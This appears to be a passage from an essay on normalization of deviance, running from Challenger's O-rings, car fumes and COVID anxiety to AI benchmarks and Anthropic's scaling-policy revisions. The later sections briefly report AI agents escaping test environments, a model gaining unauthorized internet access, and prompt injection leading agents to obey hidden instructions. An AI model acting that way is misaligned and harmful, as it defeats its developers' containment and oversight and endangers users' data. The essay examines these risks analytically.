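| 1977 | In a test, the joint opens under pressure when it should close | A NASA engineer calls leaving the design alone "unacceptable", but NASA keeps it |
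| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas eats 0.053 inches into a primary ring | NASA does not raise the damage at its top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | NASA managers accept that the secondary ring may not work as a backup | They reclassify the joint and, in March 1983, waive the rule that requires a backup |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings erode on one flight | NASA accepts that some erosion may happen on later flights |
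| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot gets past primary rings | Thiokol finds the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | Engineers discover that a primary ring on an April flight never sealed, and that its backup eroded too | NASA imposes a formal constraint on launches, then waives it for every flight |

Some erosion became acceptable in a joint that was meant to have none. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%. The ring that engineers examined in June 1985 had lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, explained that the calculation covered only rings that sealed, and that a leak test at higher pressure would catch the others. But the leak test blew holes in the putty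 that protected the rings. NASA had found damage in only one joint between segments on the first nine flights, but after it raised the test pressure for those joints, more than half of flights had some.

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why each decision made sense to the people who made it. Some signals were mixed, because flights with little or no damage often followed damaged ones, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as record cold. Eventually the damage became so regular that it seemed to show that the boosters were working as predicted. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejects the idea that anyone was playing "Russian roulette", because the engineering analysis and the safe landings had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

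The 24 safe shuttle flights before the *Challenger* accident were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. With a 1% risk, it would be about 79%. The safe flights should therefore only have about doubled anyone's odds in favour of a 1% risk over a 4% risk. They were even weaker evidence about launching in the cold, because the joints were at about 31°F when *Challenger* took off and no earlier flight had launched with joints below 53°F.

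#### Who had stopped noticing

Several of the engineers who handled the damaged rings became more alarmed over time, so repeated exposure did not simply dull their sense of danger. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that the same failure in a different joint could kill the crew. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" The organization's procedure for approving flights had become normal, and it continued even as individual engineers grew more frightened.

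Other people never heard enough about the O-ring problem to get used to it. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about it, but the chief of the Astronaut Office told the Presidential Commission that nobody he knew had been aware of it. She attributes much of the failure to "structural secrecy", meaning that senior reviewers depended on analysis from the teams whose work they were reviewing. She also blames pressure to meet the schedule and secure funding from Congress, so normalization of deviance is only one of the three causes she gives.

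The night before the launch, managers also made a mistake that had little to do with familiarity, since people fully alert to the danger could have made it too. They looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

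Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Vaughan points out that the shuttle had faults in many parts on every mission, and investigators went back over the history of the one that destroyed *Challenger*. Nobody knows how many of the other accepted faults were harmless, so the case can't show how often tolerating a fault leads to disaster. But it happened again in 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and a few days after the accident the programme's manager still doubted that it was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." NASA had reformed its safety organization after *Challenger*, but budget cuts later undid some of the changes.

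### Car fumes and cigarette smoke

NASA drifted from a written standard, but almost everyone alive today grew up with the danger from cars already in place. In *Motonormativity*, Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023) tested whether people judge this danger more leniently than others. In 2016 they had a polling company give five statements about driving to about half of 2,157 UK adults, chosen at random, and five matched statements about something else to the rest. When the statement was that people shouldn't drive in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes, 17% agreed, compared with 75% when it was about smoking.

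People were also more willing to accept serious injury as a natural risk of driving than of working. But they objected as much to a delivery driver bending safety rules to keep a business profitable as to a chef doing so. Walker and colleagues suggest that people excuse the kind of driving they and their friends do, but judge professional drivers by the usual standard.

One objection is that driving is useful in ways that smoking is not. Streetsblog USA's *The Dangers of Driving Are Way More Normalized Than We Think* (2023) quotes the activist Doug Gordon, who said that "no one drives a cigarette to the grocery store". Walker replies that this imbalance is part of his point, since society has arranged itself so that imposing exhaust fumes on the neighbours feels defensible. He may be right, but someone who accepts the fumes because driving is useful may still have noticed them. Self-interest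 doesn't fully explain the answers either, since only 31% of people who drove less than once a month or not at all agreed that people shouldn't drive in crowded areas, compared with 18% of regular drivers.

A follow-up, *Why do cars get a free ride?* (Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 2025), gave the idea only partial support. Its 2,035 participants in the Netherlands, the UK and the United States responded to both statements in each of five pairs. The gap between cigarettes and cars appeared again, at 2.15 points on a seven-point scale, and was smallest in the Netherlands. But two other pairs went the opposite way. People were less fatalistic about deaths in traffic than about deaths from disease, and less willing to subsidize drivers than cyclists. Answers to the five pairs were only weakly related, so they may not measure a single bias.

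Neither survey followed people over time, so neither can show that familiarity caused the leniency. The history of smoking suggests that familiarity need not be permanent. Goddard, who repeated the British study in the United States, said in Streetsblog USA's *Driving Is a Public Health Threat* (2024) that a decades-long campaign had changed how Americans see smoking. Goddard added that people regard smoking as a choice, whereas many Americans have no real alternative to driving. If so, better buses might change their judgement more than another reminder of the risks would.

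### Anxiety on Twitter as COVID-19 deaths rose

COVID-19 is a better test than cars of whether people keep reacting as a new danger grows, because it killed hundreds of thousands of Americans within a year, while cars became dangerous over decades. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* (Stevens, Oh and Taylor, 2021) examined 1,465 tweets from January to December 2020 that linked to news about the pandemic. A program counted words that suggest anxiety, such as "worried", in each tweet and in the article it shared. The researchers compared these counts with total US deaths on the day of the tweet.

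For articles with no anxious words, the odds that a tweet contained any were about 60% lower once deaths had passed 133,665 than when they were below 22,253. The researchers conclude that people became desensitized and that frightening news no longer frightened them. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. If the second were true, the link between anxious articles and anxious tweets should have weakened as deaths rose, but no such change was statistically significant. In the analysis of whether tweets contained any anxious words, the link appeared stronger late in the year.

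The comparison with deaths is also less informative than it sounds. A running total can only go up, so the researchers were in effect comparing early 2020 with late 2020. By late 2020, people knew much more about how the virus spread, and many had changed how they lived. Someone who wore a mask and avoided crowds may have tweeted calmly because she was coping, but the study did not measure people's behavior.

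Broader measures of mood did not follow the death toll either. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* found that negative views on Twitter peaked in late March 2020 and were lowest in June. It also cites US survey data in which anxiety affected under 8% of people before the pandemic, more than 20% in early April and about 12% from May 2020 until January 2021. People remained more anxious than before the pandemic, but their anxiety did not rise when deaths surged that winter. Unemployment also peaked in April, so some of the early anxiety may have been about money.

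A telephone survey of 1,563 adults in Iran counts against this argument. *Exposure to the COVID-19 news on social media and consequent psychological distress* reports that people who saw COVID-19 news on social media had about twice the odds of being anxious and of having changed their behaviour. But the survey questioned each person only once, in 2020, so it is weak evidence of what months of exposure do, and anxious people may have looked for more news.

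### When threats become more or less common

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that what people count as a threat depends on how many threats they have been seeing. In the first of seven experiments, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call purple dots blue. Neither warning people about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented this.

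The same thing happened with more serious judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

These well-known results suggest that people keep finding danger as it becomes rarer, whereas the worry about AI is that people will overlook danger as it becomes more common. Levari and colleagues tested an increase only once, by making blue dots more frequent, and people did become less likely to call a given dot blue. By analogy, a safety reviewer who sees an alarming AI incident every day might dismiss a borderline case that they might take seriously if they saw only one such incident a year. But none of these experiments tested how people's judgments change as threatening faces or unethical proposals become more common.

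People can also miss things because they are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many studies of visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Someone who watches thousands of harmless actions by an AI agent could overlook the one dangerous action for this reason, even if dangerous actions had never become normal.

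### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

People can also see a danger clearly, find it strange and still do nothing. In 2017, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky based a warning about AI on this observation in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three students did not react or report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so 10% of the time.

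Yudkowsky thought the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to appear calm while checking how the others reacted, so each saw calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argued that no event will similarly make everyone realize at once that AGI is close and that it is time to act. People can therefore either act without such a signal or, in words MIRI quoted in its *October 2017 Newsletter*, "not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

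Events since then mostly fit his prediction. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. Machines have done all of these, but none produced wide agreement that AGI was near. The page distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, which reveals a danger but may not show how close AGI is. The renewed public concern after Jacob Coxon's resignation is perhaps the nearest thing to an alarm so far, because it made the subject easier to raise, but it did not settle what anyone should do.

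Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on normalization, because the students in the smoky room were not used to smoke. Normalization could make the problem he describes worse, since a bystander who is bored looks even calmer than one who is pretending to be. One reader replied that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood, so a society might prepare to act on a milestone chosen in advance, even a fairly arbitrary one. Another objected that fire alarms exist because fires are common and visible, while nobody has seen AGI arrive.

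### Known faults in AI systems

Some writers think AI companies are already repeating NASA's mistake. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published in December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that these companies have grown used to relying on systems with a well-known weakness. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads the text may follow them. Companies know this but still connect agents to private files and accounts, and when no serious attack follows, they come to treat the arrangement as safe.

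The calculation about the shuttle applies here too. But unlike the cold weather that affected the O-rings, attackers look for weak software and may wait until it is worth attacking, so a quiet year is even weaker evidence about the next one.

However, accepting a known fault is not always deviance. A company might knowingly take a small risk for a large benefit, as drivers do. To show that the company has lowered its standard, a critic needs to know what the standard was. For the shuttle, a 1977 NASA document required most systems to survive a failure, and critics can compare a signed waiver with that requirement. The AI industry has no mature standard of this kind, so the charge that a company has lowered its standard is harder to prove or refute.

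#### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 is evidence against the bleakest version of the argument. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped work and changed how it trains models, whereas NASA had waived its launch constraint flight after flight. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI explained that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

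But Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, and that the faults that led to disaster were ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. A model that gets onto the internet against its developers' wishes is more like the cracked duct. Users' growing emotional attachment to GPT-4o was more like the O-rings, and OpenAI took almost a year to act on it. The pause shows that the company could still recognize a conspicuous danger, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company treats small, recurring anomalies.

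Regulators also reacted, though more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and into other computer systems. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. The delay is poor evidence of indifference, because the Commission had only had the power to inspect AI models since August, and some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the law's reach.

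### Other reasons for doing nothing

An official who has stopped noticing a danger looks the same from outside as one who sees it but has no power to act. The difference matters because what gets one to act may have no effect on the other.

| Reason for inaction | What the person thinks | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dulled perception | "Nothing unusual is happening" | A comparison with an older standard |
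| Disagreement about risk | "I have looked, and the risk is small" | Better evidence about the risk |
| Fear of looking foolish | "Nobody else seems worried" | A public signal that others are worried too |
| Commercial pressure | "It is dangerous, but stopping would cost us too much" | Rules that bind competitors as well |
| Lack of means | "It is dangerous, but I can't stop it" | Legal powers, staff or time |

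Dulled perception is a poor explanation of the American public's behaviour towards AI. Pew's surveys show widespread worry, so many of those who do nothing presumably don't know what they could do. The explanation is more plausible for people inside an organization who approve the same kind of exception every week, but even there it needs evidence of what they think. A signed waiver doesn't show whether the manager was bored by the fault, convinced that it was harmless or afraid of missing a deadline.

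Thiokol's records do show some of the reasons. In December 1985 the company asked NASA to close its file on the O-ring problem before the repair was finished. When the Presidential Commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, why he wanted to close it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." By the time of the request, Ebeling had decided that Thiokol should ship no more rocket motors until it had fixed the joint. He told the rest of the team working on the seals, but none of them had the authority to stop the shipments.

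## Ways of holding a baseline fixed

People whose perception has dulled can still recognize a change by comparing the present with something that has not shifted with their expectations. Charts, test scores, dated forecasts and written safety rules can provide that comparison, but some mislead people, and others become less useful over time or get rewritten.

### A lake that freezes or does not

Princeton, New Jersey, rarely has the floods and wildfires that make climate change obvious, but its residents skate on Lake Carnegie much less than they did a century ago. Grace Liu found that people felt this as a loss, and wondered whether yes-or-no facts, such as whether the lake froze, make gradual change easier to see. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) tested the idea in experiments with 799 participants.

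In one experiment, some people saw a chart of a fictional town's winter temperatures, while others saw a chart showing only whether the town's lake froze each winter. The researchers made the trends in the two charts equally strong. People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more, by 0.40 standard deviations, about the size of the average hindsight bias. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although their chart showed no temperatures.

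*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account, describes a further experiment with about 400 people. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to see a sudden shift, and agreed more closely about when it happened. The researchers call this shift an illusion. For example, a lake might freeze whenever the winter average is below 0°C. If the typical winter starts at −2°C and warms by 0.5°C a decade, and individual winters vary around it with a standard deviation of 2°C, the lake freezes in about 84% of winters at first, 50% after 40 years and 16% after 80. The warming is steady, but a row of "frozen" and "not frozen" marks can easily make it look sudden.

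The method therefore gets people to notice a change, but it can mislead them about how the change happened. Sometimes, though, a gradual change does affect people suddenly, as when ice becomes thick enough to hold a skater. Similarly, if an AI agent has to get ten steps right to finish a job, raising its reliability on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of finishing from 11% to 60%. A manager may then go from never using the agent to using it every day, even though it improved gradually.

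A yes-or-no measure also stops being informative once the answer is always the same. After the lake's last frozen winter, the chart would look identical whether the town warmed by one more degree or five. The answer to "Can AI win olympiad gold?" has been yes since July 2025, so the question can't measure progress since then.

### Joining many tests into one scale

Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models, wear out in the same way when every new model scores close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI tries to get around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. A simple version of the underlying statistics is

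expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The table applies this to three imaginary models.

| Model | Old test (D = 0) | New test (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Early (C = 0) | 50% | 2% |
| Middle (C = 2) | 88% | 12% |
| Late (C = 4) | 98% | 50% |

On the old test, the late model seems to improve on the middle model much less than the middle model improved on the early one. On the common scale, the two improvements are the same size. The middle model's scores on both tests connect the other two models, even if nobody gave the early model the new test or the late model the old one.

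*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who feels that little has happened since GPT-5 can see that the record is now 24 points above GPT-5's score, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

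But those points are hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the "y" is the vertical axis of a progress chart) argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure the distance between them, because a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability or a trivial one. A common scale makes distances comparable only if its assumed curve is right and the links between old and new tests are good. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar scale to track the price of AI, relies on ten benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones and finds that its measurement error varies greatly.

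### Measuring AI in human working time

The non-profit METR tests AI models and measures their ability in a unit that people already understand, the time a task takes human experts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts this approach with Epoch's, which can combine more kinds of benchmark but produces a number with no meaning outside its own scale. According to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

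A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

Getting used to chatbots doesn't change how long an expert needs for a task, so human working time is a steadier baseline than anyone's impression of progress. But METR has had to change its tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, too short to measure the newest models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR's estimates of the pace of progress rose when it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Differences between an old chart and a new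 one may therefore reflect changes in the tasks as well as in the models.

The tasks also mostly involve software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check. A model that fails half the time may be useful for drafting code that someone will test, but not for running a hospital's records system.

### A test that wore out in six months

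ARC-AGI-3 places an AI agent in a series of unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading AI models scored under 1%. The table shows later results.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
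| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups use different "harnesses", the software that surrounds a model and passes information to it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the 99.9% came from OpenAI's own harness. The choice of harness made a 37-point difference, but Constantin's title is too strong, since no harness would have got such a score out of a much weaker model.

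The test could still distinguish September's model from November's on the standard setup, but could barely do so on the adapted one. The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months therefore combines progress in the models with a change in the test conditions. The like-for-like rise, to 70.3%, was still very fast.

The previous version of the test is also becoming too easy. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in its annual contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. A fixed test is therefore a good baseline for a few months, after which researchers need a harder one and some way to relate its scores to the old ones.

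### Dated forecasts and old models

People misremember what they expected, so a forecast is most useful if it has a date, a number and a rule for deciding whether it came true. In 2010 the journalist Timothy B. Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made a bet about self-driving cars. The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won, as he mentions in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

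An old chatbot is the best record of its own abilities, so a researcher could show people unlabelled answers to the same question from a 2023 model and a current one, and ask which is better. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, works in much the same way. *Frontier Lag*, which examines how academic papers represent AI's abilities, repeated its analysis with Chatbot Arena ratings in place of Epoch's index, and its main results pointed in the same direction.

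Such comparisons reveal progress only if the questions are hard enough and the old model is still available. When a company withdraws a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, outsiders can no longer ask it new questions. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose files the developer has published, but it is worth keeping the harness too, given how much it mattered on ARC-AGI-3. If only old posts survive, a program can compare them with new ones, as Dai and colleagues' monitoring system did.

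### Anthropic's promise to pause

People can also write down what would count as dangerous before they get used to it. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy named dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and matched them with safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), recalls the company's original commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind.

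The policy did influence what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models were unlikely to help with such weapons, even though it had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, says he believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without the policy.

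On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned several of the stronger safeguards it had promised into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will still delay its work in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

The company's main reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. More powerful models came out before longer laboratory studies could finish. The policy, like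 the lake chart, imposed a yes-or-no answer on a gradual change.

Karnofsky adds that the policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But the same problem could affect any threshold if the people who measure it also bear the consequences of crossing it.

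Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promise, but argues that it still broke a promise people had relied on. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign*, Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new emphasis on publishing risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a clear line, a company could justify each small increase in risk and never reach a point where it had to stop.

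Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the promise was never absolute, because a clause in the older policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. Before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if others did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

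### Revision or drift

As with the tests people set for intelligence, revising a threshold is justified if new knowledge shows that the old one was in the wrong place. It is drift if people move the threshold because it has become inconvenient or because crossing it now seems normal.

Anthropic learned from experience that its thresholds were ambiguous, which is a good reason to change how it measures danger. It is a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because uncertainty can also justify more caution, as it did in May 2025. The argument from competition was not new. In its 2023 proposal for such policies, METR had already discussed what to do if less careful companies rushed ahead, and Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery either.

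In the new policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is a useful standard for judging the change. One reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that the highest requirements are difficult to meet alone, so by its own standard at least part of the change looks like drift. Anthropic would reply that stopping alone could make the world less safe, which is a claim about risk and not just convenience.

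The timing of one change also looks suspicious. The old policy required a special safety case once AI could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could fit two years of progress into one. However, Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

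Smaller changes had attracted less attention. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* complained that the main version history did not flag the removal of an earlier promise of this kind, although a linked document did discuss it. In May 2025 the company narrowed the range of insiders its security had to be able to stop. These changes resemble drift more than the rewrite does, because each was easy to miss. But some later revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee it the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

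Anthropic keeps the earlier versions online, so a critic can measure the total change since 2023 instead of only comparing each version with the one before. The company can still change its standards.

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the remaining research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic had once promised to do something similar, but it had dropped that promise before it chose to pause.

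In April, Mowshowitz wrote that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. He set this criterion in advance but didn't define "extended", so he may have to decide what counts after seeing how long the pause lasts.
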